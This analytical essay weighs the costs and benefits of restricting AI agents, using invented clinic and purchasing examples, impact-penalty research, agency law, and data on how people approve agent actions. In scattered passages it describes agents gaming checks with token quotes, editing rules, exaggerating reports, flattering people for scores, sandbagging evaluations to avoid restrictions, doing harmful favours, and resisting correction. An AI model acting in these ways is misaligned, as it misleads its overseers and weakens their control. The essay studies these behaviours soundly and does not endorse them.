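The purchasing case illustrates these arguments in money terms, again with invented figures. The company places 2,000 orders above £200 each year, of which 1,600 are small (under £1,000) and 400 are large. Getting three quotes instead of one costs £40 in staff time per order. Comparing them saves an average of £10 on a small order and £100 on a large one. The rule therefore costs £80,000 a year and saves £56,000, a net loss of £24,000. If it covered only the large orders, it would cost £16,000 and save £40,000, a net gain of £24,000.

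The agent can work all of this out from its records, but it cannot see that the rule also discourages staff from steering orders to their friends' firms, because an order that nobody steered looks like any other. The finance director estimates that this deterrence is worth £20,000 a year on the small orders. Its value on the large orders is the same in every case below, so it can be left out.

Under the strict restriction, the agent either collects three real quotes for every order without commenting on the policy or finds a workaround. For small orders, it could ask two suppliers it knows to be expensive, which costs £5 of staff time instead of £40. The files would show perfect compliance, but the comparison would save nothing and the deterrence would disappear. The working definition excludes such token quotes because they are not an intended route. However, designers who removed only the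 agent's incentive to change the rule would not have prevented them.

If the agent has a duty to report, it sends the finance director one page that gives the costs and savings and notes that the agent's records can't show what the rule prevents. She exempts small orders but has staff check 80 of them a year at £50 each, which preserves £15,000 worth of the rule's deterrent effect.

If the company allows honest advocacy, the agent might accurately state in every order confirmation how many days the quotes took. Department heads then complain, and the director exempts small orders to quiet them before anyone considers spot checks. An unrestricted agent gets the same result faster by changing the threshold to £1,000.

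| What the agent does | Net saving in the records | Deterrence on small orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule fully | −£24,000 | £20,000 | −£4,000 |
| Collects token quotes for small orders | £16,000 | £0 | £16,000 |
| Campaigns, or edits the threshold | £24,000 | £0 | £24,000 |
| Reports, and the director adds spot checks | £20,000 | £15,000 | £35,000 |

Strict obedience costs the company £28,000 a year compared with the unrestricted agent, while the agent that reports is worth £11,000 more than the unrestricted one. The reporting agent does better because the director knows something the agent doesn't. If deterrence on the small orders were worth £60,000 instead of £20,000, strict obedience would be worth £36,000 and editing the threshold still only £24,000. The unrestricted agent would edit the threshold in either case, because its records would be identical.

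The director could also ask the agent to draft a new policy. As in the experiments, the result would depend on the goal she gave it. If she asked it only to minimise recorded costs, it would propose just a £1,000 threshold. It might come up with the spot checks itself if she also asked it to guard against favouritism. Unlike the AI tax planner, though, the agent would be writing a rule for its own work, so she would be safer giving the job to an agent that isn't scored on purchasing.

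The agent's reports raise a milder version of the same problem. If the director exempts small orders, the agent's recorded result improves by £48,000, so the agent has a motive to exaggerate. The company could keep scoring the agent as if the old rule still applied, and reward it separately for accurate reports. To check accuracy, the company could exempt 200 randomly chosen small orders and compare the costs with the agent's forecast.

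All this assumes that the director reads the report. For each year she leaves it unread, the company is £28,000 worse off than if the agent had edited the threshold, and making up that loss would take about two and a half years under her better rule.

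## Beneficial side effects that nobody rewards

Honest explanation and Saturday opening accounted for the whole gap between the clinic's restricted agent and the ideal one, but that calculation included only missed appointments and harm. An agent's actions can also have beneficial side effects, which are good results that its assigned objective does not reward.

### Two schedules and a pharmacy queue

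The pharmacy next to the clinic is crowded every day at noon, when the morning's patients arrive with their prescriptions. The agent has found two possible schedules for next month, and each would prevent 20 missed appointments. One of them also happens to spread patients over the day, which shortens the pharmacy queue. The clinic values the shorter wait as much as preventing 8 missed appointments, because the people in the queue are its own patients.

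| Schedule | Missed appointments prevented | Benefit of a shorter queue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Spread | 20 | 8 | 28 |

Both schedules give an incentive-following agent the same score, so it is indifferent between them. If it chooses at random, it delivers 24 on average, 4 less than an agent that also cared about the queue. It may instead break the tie the same way every month, perhaps by taking the first schedule on its list. The clinic then loses either 8 every month or nothing.

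An agent penalized for every side effect always chooses the clustered schedule, because a shorter queue would be a change outside its task. It therefore loses the full 8.

The clinic could tell an indifferent agent to break ties in favour of other people, but exact ties are rare. Suppose the spread schedule prevents only 19 missed appointments. Its total is then 27, which is 7 more than the clustered schedule's. An agent that strictly follows its incentives would still reject it, because the clustered schedule prevents one more missed appointment.

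The unrestricted agent in the clinic's first calculation would also reject it, because the attendance figures don't include the pharmacy queue. The restriction therefore causes no loss compared with that agent, and the loss of 7 arises only in comparison with an agent that does good on its own initiative, as a considerate receptionist might.

Penalising every side effect can still make sense, because some side effects are bad. Add a third schedule that prevents 20 missed appointments but lengthens the queue, doing harm worth 8. An agent that picks among the three 20-appointment schedules at random now delivers 12, 20 or 28, an average of 20. The penalised agent delivers 20 every time. More generally, if a side effect is good with probability $q$ and then worth $g$, and otherwise does harm $h$, avoiding all side effects beats ignoring them when

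$$(1-q)\,h > q\,g$$

This will often hold. People arrange their homes and workplaces to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to spoil something than improve it. The argument is weaker for the noon queue, which nobody arranged.

### Why objectives leave so much out

The clinic could have included the queue in the agent's objective, but designers often leave such things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* by comparing an agent's reward to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every situation, and hardly anyone can write one. For example, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. The reasons for such gaps in contracts mostly apply to rewards too.

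| Why a contract has gaps | The same gap in the clinic agent's objective |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of everything | Nobody at the clinic thought about the pharmacy |
| Working out and writing terms takes effort | Somebody did, but getting the pharmacy's data would take weeks |
| A court could not verify the facts | Nobody can measure how much a wait bothers each patient |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The clinic plans to revise the objective after a trial |
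| A court can fill the gap later | The managers will settle odd cases as they come up |

The last two gaps are deliberate, because it can be wise to wait for better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". A more careful clinic would have fewer gaps but would still have some.

Measuring more of a job and rewarding it more strongly can make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. In a related example, a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives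 them a reason to tell customers that working cars need fixing.

Suppose the clinic's agent has ten hours of computing time a week. Each of the first five hours it spends on scheduling prevents three missed appointments, and each of the next five prevents only one. An hour spent answering patients' questions about their prescriptions is as valuable as preventing two missed appointments, but nobody measures that benefit. Splitting the time equally would be as valuable as preventing 15 + 10 = 25 missed appointments. An agent rewarded only for attendance spends all ten hours on scheduling and prevents 15 + 5 = 20.

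A fixed salary works for teachers because most of them have other reasons to teach well. An agent that acts only on its reward would be indifferent between answering questions and doing nothing if that reward were flat. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest weakening a machine's reward rather than making it flat. A self-driving car, for example, may need a weaker reward for speed so that its much less reliable reward for letting other drivers in has some effect on how it drives.

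They also suggest rewarding an agent for the wider results of its work, which economists call "selling the firm to the agent". A system that tags photographs on a social network might earn rewards for the network's growth and lose them for bad publicity. The clinic could reward its agent for patients' satisfaction with the whole visit, including the wait at the pharmacy. But every addition to the objective gives the agent something new to influence. For example, an agent rewarded for satisfaction scores has a reason to flatter patients just before they fill in the survey.

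### What fills the gaps

Human workers routinely follow terms that their written contracts omit but law and custom supply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because it is rewarded only for carrying boxes. A person with the same contract walks round the vase, because she knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, that others might hear of it, and that she would feel guilty.

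These norms depend on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for badly injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred and think breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that an instruction to minimise impact could replace common sense.

Norms also prevent harm more than they encourage extra good. Movers who break a vase have to pay for it, but if they see a cat about to knock one over and walk on, they may get only a reproachful look. Many human receptionists would never have noticed the pharmacy queue.

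An agent that learns only from its reward has no norms to fill the gaps in that reward, so it gives no weight to anything the reward omits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought such an agent would need some way to consult the norms of the place where it works, since no fixed list of values would suit every place. Language models come closer to this because they have learned from human writing how people usually behave at work, and developers train them further to be helpful. But employers can't discipline a model by docking its wages, and it has no information about a particular clinic's customs unless someone provides it.

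The forum essay *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* suggests that considerate behaviour could come from the type of goal an agent has. Someone who cares only about baking one cake doesn't mind if the oven melts afterwards. A chef who bakes the same cake for the good of a restaurant puts the eggs back where colleagues will find them and wipes down the counter for the next person. The essay proposes building agents that treat all their goals as steps in a larger plan, even if there is no final goal behind them. A commenter objects that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and that the essay doesn't explain why such an agent would respect people who want something else. The reply is that some resources, like clean plates and money, are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that leaves them available will rarely get in anyone's way.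 The idea is still informal, as its author acknowledges in the comments.

### How impact penalties treat good effects

Researchers have mostly studied side effects to prevent damage, and their methods differ in how they treat an agent that happens to help. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, want an AI that does its job but otherwise leaves the world much as it would have been if nobody had switched it on. The AI maximises $u - \mu R$, where $u$ is its goal, $R$ is its impact and $\mu$ is the weight on impact. It estimates this impact by comparing the probabilities of a huge number of facts with and without itself, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly gain great power without changing some of them.

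A shorter pharmacy queue adds to this measure just as a longer one does. Armstrong and Levinstein say that they want low negative impact but that nobody can define the negative impacts in advance, so they look for ways to allow chosen benefits. For example, two AIs could each calculate one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each acts as if the other were switched off, so neither expects the laser to hit. But designers have to choose such a benefit beforehand, and nobody had thought of the shorter queue.

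Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, measures impact by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Designers give the agent $n$ auxiliary goals in addition to its task. In a later version, it then maximises

$$r(a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl| V_i(a) - V_i(\text{nothing}) \bigr|$$

where $r(a)$ is the task reward for taking action $a$ in the present situation, $V_i(a)$ is the most the agent could go on to earn on auxiliary goal $i$ after that action, $V_i(\text{nothing})$ is the most it could earn on that goal after doing nothing instead, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random, and in small grid worlds as few as five were enough. This works because breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, probably including whatever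 the designers should have asked for.

The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized as much for gains as for losses. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to get a prescription filled by one o'clock, and the agent could do this 40% of the time if it left the schedule alone. A new schedule that raises the figure to 70% incurs the same penalty as one that lowers it to 10%.

Turner and colleagues deliberately penalized gains as well as losses. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid being switched off can achieve more on its other goals than one that is switched off, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage hiding. The clinic therefore gives up the 8 points for protection against an agent that resists correction. That could be a good trade for a very powerful agent, but it is harder to justify for one that only books appointments.

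Relative reachability, the measure in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. It averages this loss over all possible states and gives no credit for states that become easier to reach. The penalty therefore discourages an agent from lengthening a queue but gives it no reason to shorten one.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else. Its method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The basic version is the only one of these methods that would reward the agent for shortening the queue, since that would make some later errands easier. But it also brings back the incentive to take the hungry customer's sushi, because the food might be useful for a future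 task.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues added a baseline. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that an imaginary agent that had done nothing could also have achieved it. The food would have been eaten anyway, so the agent gains nothing by taking it. For the same reason, it gains nothing by making the pharmacy faster than it would have been. The baseline removes the rewards for both meddling and helping, because both make something possible that otherwise would not have been.

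The 2020 paper also corrects a weakness in the approach that had worked in the earlier test worlds, which compared each action with doing nothing at that step. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. If the comparison is instead with a world in which the agent had never acted, the vase is intact in that world, and the agent has a reason to go back and close the door. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether an agent prevents damage that its own earlier actions would otherwise cause.

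The methods compare as follows on the original choice between two schedules that each prevent 20 missed appointments, assuming that a shorter queue makes later tasks easier.

| Method | Agent's score if the queue gets shorter | If it gets longer | Clinic's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Unchanged | Unchanged | 4 |
| Low-impact AI | Lower | Lower | 8 |
| Attainable utility preservation | Lower | Lower | 8 |
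| Relative reachability | Unchanged | Lower | 4 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | Higher | Lower | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | Unchanged | Lower | 4 |

### What the penalties did in SafeLife

For a time, researchers could try these methods only in very small worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which coloured cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The paper described impact measures as needing further research before anyone could use them at that scale. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which the agent derived from what it saw while exploring at random. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and the researchers counted any disturbance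 of green cells as a side effect.

| Task | Reward compared with an unpenalised agent | Side effects compared with an unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

In two of the four tasks, the penalised agent was both more careful and better at its job. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped it learn. They acknowledge that a penalty may inevitably lower the reward of an agent that already plays perfectly. They also found that a large enough penalty makes the agent stop moving altogether.

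These results show that an agent can avoid damage with little or no loss of reward, at least in a game. They don't measure how much good an agent gave up, because the scoring treated every change to a green cell as damage. If SafeLife had included a pharmacy queue, the same scoring would have counted a shorter queue as a side effect to avoid.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* later applied the same approach to language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers but keeps the absolute difference, so it penalizes an action even if every overseer rates it above the default.

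### Favours for other agents

Today's language-model agents often help without being rewarded. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put pairs of agents to work on separate tasks in shared code repositories, with no shared reward. One agent needed changes to files that only the other could edit, and it was supposed to request them through a reviewer. When the reviewer became unavailable, the other agent could make the changes as a favour, but it had nothing to gain because it never needed anything in return.

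Across four models, the owners did such favours in 47% of tasks. About half the time they volunteered after seeing a request meant for the reviewer. This suggests that language models have picked up something like the norms that fill gaps in human contracts, although the experiment can't show where the habit comes from.

In some tasks, the obvious way to do a favour broke software belonging to an absent team, although a safe change was also available. An owner could see the agent that needed help, but not the team that the obvious change would harm. In these tasks, 44% of the favours did avoidable harm, with rates ranging from at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to as much as 75% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

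Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm, using only GPT-6 Luna. One method was a penalty for harming the absent team. Another was feedback after each task, which either listed the edited files when something had broken or identified the exact change responsible. Their percentages work out to these numbers for 200 tasks that each contained a trap:

| Condition | Helped safely | Helped but did harm | Did not help |
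|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87 | 68 | 45 |
| Penalty for harm | 107 | 34 | 59 |
| Feedback listing edited files | 123 | 42 | 35 |
| Feedback identifying the cause | 138 | 36 | 26 |

The penalty halved the harmful favours. The agents helped less often overall but did more safe favours than before. A penalty for harm alone therefore avoids much of the loss that comes from penalising every side effect. Feedback preserved even more of the help. But both methods need someone who knows which absent people an action has harmed. The researchers knew because they had written tests for the absent team's software, but no such test exists for most of the people a clinic's agent might affect.

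The researchers also told agents to edit only what their own task required, the nearest thing they tried to a strict incentive-follower. In a run that mixed trap tasks with harmless ones, favours fell from 86% of tasks to none, and the owners still completed all their own work. The agents that needed the changes had succeeded in 86% of their tasks before, and almost all of those now failed. This directly measures how much completed work a company that runs both agents can lose under the restriction, before subtracting the harm that favours do to absent teams. The loss is so large because the reviewer was unavailable, so the agents couldn't get help the proper way.

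Owners also dropped unrewarded help first when time was short. They did favours in 86% of tasks with 15 turns per task and in 43% with 8 turns. With 4 turns they did none, though they still finished 98% of their own tasks. When the researchers explicitly told them to help, they did favours in 87% of tasks even with 4 turns. They had enough time to help, but without an instruction they spent it on their own work, much as Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict for the unmeasured part of a job.

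The clinic's agent could make the absent-team mistake too. If the pharmacy has hired an extra assistant for the noon rush, spreading patients over the day would leave her idle at noon and her colleagues overworked at four, and the benefit of 8 could turn into a harm. The agent can't see this from the clinic's records, and the pharmacy never asked for its help.

### Reporting wrongdoing

The hardest case of unrequested help is when an agent finds evidence that its principal is harming people. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) notes that recent evaluations have found agents reporting wrongdoing, and describes SnitchBench, which measures how often agents contact government authorities or the media when they see evidence of great harm.

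If a clinic is billing an insurer for visits that never happened, a strict incentive-follower would not try to stop the fraud, because nobody has assigned it that task. It could still refuse to write the false bills, since it takes the law as given, but refusing wouldn't stop the fraud because someone else can write them.

Whether agents should report depends heavily on how often they are wrong. Suppose the same agent keeps the books of 10,000 clinics, of which 20 are committing fraud. It recognises 18 of the 20 and wrongly suspects about 100 (1%) of the honest clinics. If it reports every clinic it suspects, only about 15% of its roughly 118 reports are correct, even though it judges about 99% of clinics correctly.

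Suppose a correct report to the authorities is worth 50 and a false one does 20 in harm through investigations and damaged reputations. The agent could instead report to a compliance officer inside the clinic. A false report would then do only 1 in harm, because the officer can usually clear it up in an hour, but a correct report would be worth only 25 on average, because some officers will bury it.

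| Honest clinics wrongly suspected | Net value of reporting to authorities | Net value of reporting inside the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1,100 | 350 |
| 0.1% | 700 | 440 |

With the higher error rate, reporting to the authorities does more harm than good, though internal reports are still worthwhile. The authorities are the better choice with the lower rate. The value of a correct report also depends on severity. If the agent finds faked safety data for a drug that is killing people, a correct report could be worth far more than 50, which would justify many false alarms.

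The calculation leaves out some risks that are greater for AI agents than for human whistleblowers. Unlike human bookkeepers, copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. If a new billing code happens to look like double billing, every clinic that uses the code could face an investigation in the same week. Someone could also plant false documents to get a rival reported. An agent usually sees only part of the records and has no colleague to ask about innocent explanations. Asking permission first works for most other unrequested help, but it is little use when the person who would give permission is the suspect.

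A clinic that fears false reports may also keep the agent away from its accounts and so lose the agent's help with honest bookkeeping. Clinics that are committing fraud have the strongest reason to keep the agent out, so it would be left monitoring mostly honest ones.

A test that gives agents evidence of serious harm and counts their reports can estimate how many of the 20 guilty clinics they would catch, but not how many of the 9,980 honest ones they would accuse. To estimate false accusations, testers would need to give agents innocent records that look suspicious, such as two same-day bills for a patient who came back in the afternoon.

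## Recovering useful behaviour through permission

The clinic's managers would probably agree to Saturday opening, honest explanations and a shorter pharmacy queue if someone asked them. The main reply to the losses described so far is therefore that the agent should propose actions outside its assigned work and let a person with authority accept or refuse them. The managers would be approving real actions while the agent is at work, whereas in MONA an overseer's approval shapes the agent during training.

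An agent that asked permission for every action would save the clinic very little effort, so the managers also have to decide what it may do without asking.

### Scope and implied authority

An agent's scope is the actions its principal has authorised it to take without asking. Nobody can list all of them in advance. The law has long faced this problem with human agents, and *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares the law's solution with the way computer scientists specify what an AI agent should do.

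In agency law, an agent's actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent to do. It includes implied authority to do whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. For example, an agent told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier. If the principal sets a $100 limit and wants delivery by 10 a.m., the agent may reasonably pay UPS $95 rather than the Postal Service $75, given recent problems with the mail. An agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

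A reasonable receptionist whose job is to reduce missed appointments would assume she may tell patients why a follow-up matters. She would probably also feel free to pick the schedule that shortens the pharmacy queue if it prevented as many missed appointments as the alternatives. But she wouldn't assume she may open the clinic on Saturdays. In the invented figures used earlier, implied authority covers honest explanation, which adds 15 points, so she would need to ask only about Saturday opening, which adds 10.

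Like the duty to report bad rules, permission to explain recovers lost value only if the agent has a motive to use it. That motive could be a separate reward for accurate information or the helpful habits that language models pick up in training.

Implied authority also relies on good judgement, which the law backs with penalties that don't work on software, since an AI agent can't pay back the $50. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. They add that the right choice may not be obvious during a bird flu outbreak, when the agent has to weigh a high price against coming back without a staple food.

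An agent can fail its principal while staying within its scope. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $450 and at $425. The agent buys at $450 because the company that runs it has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with their relationship. Riedl and Desai argue that the usual aims of alignment training (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) don't cover this duty.

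### What developers tell their models to do

When a principal's instructions don't cover a situation, an agent built on a language model does what its developer trained it to do. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of the behaviour they want, and these work as a kind of default implied authority.

OpenAI's rules set out a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users. Under the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should obey developers and users unless the request falls into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. It should limit the harm from its own mistakes by controlling side effects, staying within bounds, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make informed decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent with incomplete instructions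 should fill in the details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI also commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) for the 18 August 2026 update concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about a model's limits.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and practical wisdom over strict rules. It makes exceptions where errors would be severe, the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, begin their summary by saying that Claude models should be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing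 AI, and "broadly ethical", which includes being honest.

Neither company wrote these principles for a booking agent, so the entries below are inferences from them.

| Act | Under OpenAI's principles | Under Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Explain honestly why a follow-up matters | Yes, it helps patients decide for themselves | Yes, it is honest and useful |
| Hint at cancer when cancer is unlikely | No, it misinforms the decision | No, it is dishonest |
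| Choose the schedule that shortens the pharmacy queue | Yes, as a detail the clinic left open, after checking the effect | Yes, and care for others is a reason to do it |
| Propose Saturday opening | Yes, the managers still decide | Yes, the managers still decide |
| Loosen a check on its own work | No, it is out of bounds | No, it weakens human oversight |

On this reading, both companies allow their models to do nearly everything that the strict restriction gives up, as long as people still make the decisions about rules. They differ most clearly on side effects. OpenAI treats them mainly as something to control, so a shorter queue is acceptable, but the agent has no reason to look for one. Anthropic wants "genuine care", which gives the agent a reason to look but also more opportunity to be wrong about what the pharmacy wants.

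A written principle doesn't guarantee the behaviour. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, many of GPT-6 Luna's favours still caused avoidable harm.

### Asking every time or asking once

A principal can approve each action separately or give a standing grant that covers a whole class of actions. Suppose the clinic's agent sends 2,000 messages a month and a manager needs one minute to check each. That comes to about 33 hours of work. Checking is worthwhile when

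$$k \cdot p \cdot h > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that a message is harmful, $h$ is the harm it would do, $k$ is the share of harmful messages that the manager catches, and $c$ is the cost of checking one. If one message in 100 is harmful and putting it right takes 200 minutes of staff time, the expected harm is 2 minutes per message. A manager who catches 80% of the bad ones saves 1.6 minutes for each minute spent. A manager who catches fewer than half would do better to stop checking.

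Permission can also come too late. If a patient cancels a 9:30 appointment at 9:10 and the manager reads requests at noon, an agent that has to ask before offering the slot to someone else will leave it empty.

A standing grant avoids both problems. The managers could spend half an hour wording an explanation and then let the agent send it to anyone due a follow-up. Standing grants suit actions that are similar to each other and easy to reverse. Opening on Saturdays is a single large decision, so a separate request makes more sense.

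### How much freedom to grant

Standing grants usually come with a limit, such as a maximum price. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses how tight the limit should be. In its model, each situation has a right action $\theta$, called the state. The agent observes $\theta$, but the principal doesn't and can only choose which actions to permit. The principal wants the agent's action $a$ to equal $\theta$ and loses $(a-\theta)^2$ when it doesn't. The agent aims at $\theta + b$, where $b$ is its bias.

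In the clinic, $\theta$ could be how urgent a patient's follow-up really is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a$ could be how urgent the agent's message makes it sound. Suppose all levels of urgency are equally common, and an agent rewarded for attendance makes every follow-up sound 0.2 more urgent than it is.

If the clinic lets this agent write what it likes, every message is off by 0.2 and the average loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If the clinic requires the same message for everyone, at the middle level of 0.5, it removes the bias but also stops the agent from using what it knows about each patient. The average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, which is about twice as large.

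A cap does better than either. Suppose no message may sound more urgent than 0.8. For patients whose real urgency is below 0.6, the cap changes nothing and the loss is still 0.04. All the others get a message at exactly 0.8. That is 0.2 too urgent for a patient at 0.6, correct for a patient at 0.8, and 0.2 too mild for a patient at 1. Over this range the squared error averages a third of 0.04, so the total is

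$$0.6 \times 0.04 + 0.4 \times \frac{0.04}{3} \approx 0.029$$

Bergemann and colleagues show that the best cap for an agent with a known bias $b$ below 0.5 is $1-b$, which is 0.8 here. Applying the same cap to an unbiased agent loses about 0.003, because the agent would have got every message right and now understates the most urgent cases for no benefit.

Their formulas give these average losses for other levels of bias:

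| Agent's bias | Free choice | Cap at 0.8 | Best cap for that bias | One fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 (no cap needed) | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.119 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The right restriction therefore depends on how much the principal trusts the agent's aims. Compared with free choice, a cap at 0.8 loses a little capability when the agent is unbiased, but becomes more beneficial as the bias increases. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the agent's knowledge is no longer worth using.

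The row for a bias of 0.3 also shows why limited permission can be better than a plain yes or no. A manager who could only accept or reject the agent's free choice should reject it, because the clinic loses 0.090 if she accepts and 0.083 if she rejects. With a cap of 0.7, the clinic still uses most of the agent's knowledge and loses only 0.054.

A principal rarely knows the bias exactly. Bergemann and colleagues show that, as long as no possible bias is too large, the best cap is then

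$$1 - \sqrt{\bar b^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average bias the principal expects and $\sigma^2$ is the variance, a measure of how uncertain the principal is. Suppose the clinic thinks its agent is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.4. The average is still 0.2, but the best cap falls from 0.8 to about 0.72. If the agent turns out to be unbiased, the clinic loses about 0.008 instead of 0.003. So even a trustworthy agent has a capability cost when its principal can't tell that it is trustworthy.

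The model assumes that a message that is too mild is no worse than one that is too alarming by the same amount. This may be wrong in a clinic, because the cap understates the very cases where a missed follow-up could kill someone. A clinic that worries more about missed follow-ups than about alarming patients unnecessarily should set a higher cap, or let the agent exceed it with a nurse's approval.

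### When a test can justify wider permission

An agent could earn wider permission by passing a test. Bergemann and colleagues ask when this works if the agent can do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Because an agent can't fake an ability it lacks, a high score is informative, but a low score may be deliberate.

Suppose first that more capable agents are less biased. A weaker agent has a bias of 0.3 and should get a cap of 0.7, while a stronger one has a bias of 0.1 and should get a cap of 0.9. The stronger agent chooses to pass the hard test because passing brings more freedom. The weaker agent also wants the looser cap but can't pass. In this case, testing gives the principal as good a result as knowing each agent's capability and bias.

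If the stronger agent is instead the more biased one, it should get the tighter cap, but it can deliberately fail the test to get the looser one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias rises with capability, testing does no better for the principal than a single cap for all agents. In mixed cases, such as when moderately capable agents are the most biased, the principal has to treat some agents alike but can still give more freedom to those that show they are very capable.

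Developers' safety policies often require stricter safeguards for models that show dangerous capabilities, which gives a strategic model a reason to hide them. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Such tests can still be useful, because their result assumes that every agent games its score and that testers can't detect this. But a low score alone is a poor reason to widen an agent's permissions. Measuring bias directly would help if the agent couldn't recognise the evaluation as a test. For example, testers could check whether the clinic agent's messages match patients' real urgency.

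The model is preliminary and deliberately simple. It assumes that the principal knows how bias varies with capability, which nobody has established for real systems.

### What people do when an agent asks

Permission protects the principal only if someone considers the request. Some of the best figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask for approval before each action by default.

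In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interrupting works only if the damage is still reversible when the user notices it.

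People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude Code partly compensated by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. The figures rely on Claude's classifications and cover only one company's models.

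Later figures suggest that users often approve requests without much thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A plan gives users more to evaluate than a request to run one more command, where they are mostly just letting the agent continue.

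Many users had also permanently widened the agent's permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

To measure how well people check, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. Partway through, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the clinic calculation, a manager who caught 13.6% of harmful messages would save about 16 seconds for every minute of checking.

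The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the true rate may be higher. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its own product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the developer Simon Willison agrees that people tire of confirming actions and that constant prompts won't produce safe behaviour. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

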